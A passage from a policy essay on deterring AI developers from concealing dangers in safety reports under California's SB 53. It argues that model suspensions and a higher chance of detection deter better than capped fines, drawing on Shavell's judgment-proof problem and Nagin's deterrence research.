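American authorities can also hurt a developer in ways that the $1 million limit does not cover. California's transport regulators fined Cruise very little, but losing its permits stopped the business. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, which could easily cost a developer more than any penalty under SB 53. A state or federal law could punish a knowingly false safety report with a similar suspension. A suspension costs more when the model is worth more, so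 lawmakers would not need to update the punishment each time revenues rose. It would also harm customers who depended on the model, so regulators would need to reserve it for deliberate lies.

Compensation after the fact cannot deter the worst outcomes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell explained that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. At $10.5 million per life, the figure used by the families of the 737 MAX crash victims, an engineered epidemic that killed a million people would cost $10.5 trillion, more than any AI developer could pay. Once a company is bankrupt, its owners lose no more if the damages are a hundred times its value than if they are ten times, and survivors would go mostly uncompensated.

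So a penalty for concealing such a danger has to apply before the danger causes harm, and someone has to discover the concealment without a disaster to reveal it. Raising the chance of discovery may deter concealment more than raising the fine. Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that people respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Most of that research is about individuals and ordinary crime, and a company's lawyers may weigh fines more carefully than an individual weighs a prison term. But better detection also reduces the fine needed to deter a lie, which matters when fines are capped. In the example of the $40 million lie, raising the chance of discovery from one in three to near certainty would cut the penalty needed from $120 million to about $40 million, which is still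 forty times California's limit for a single violation.
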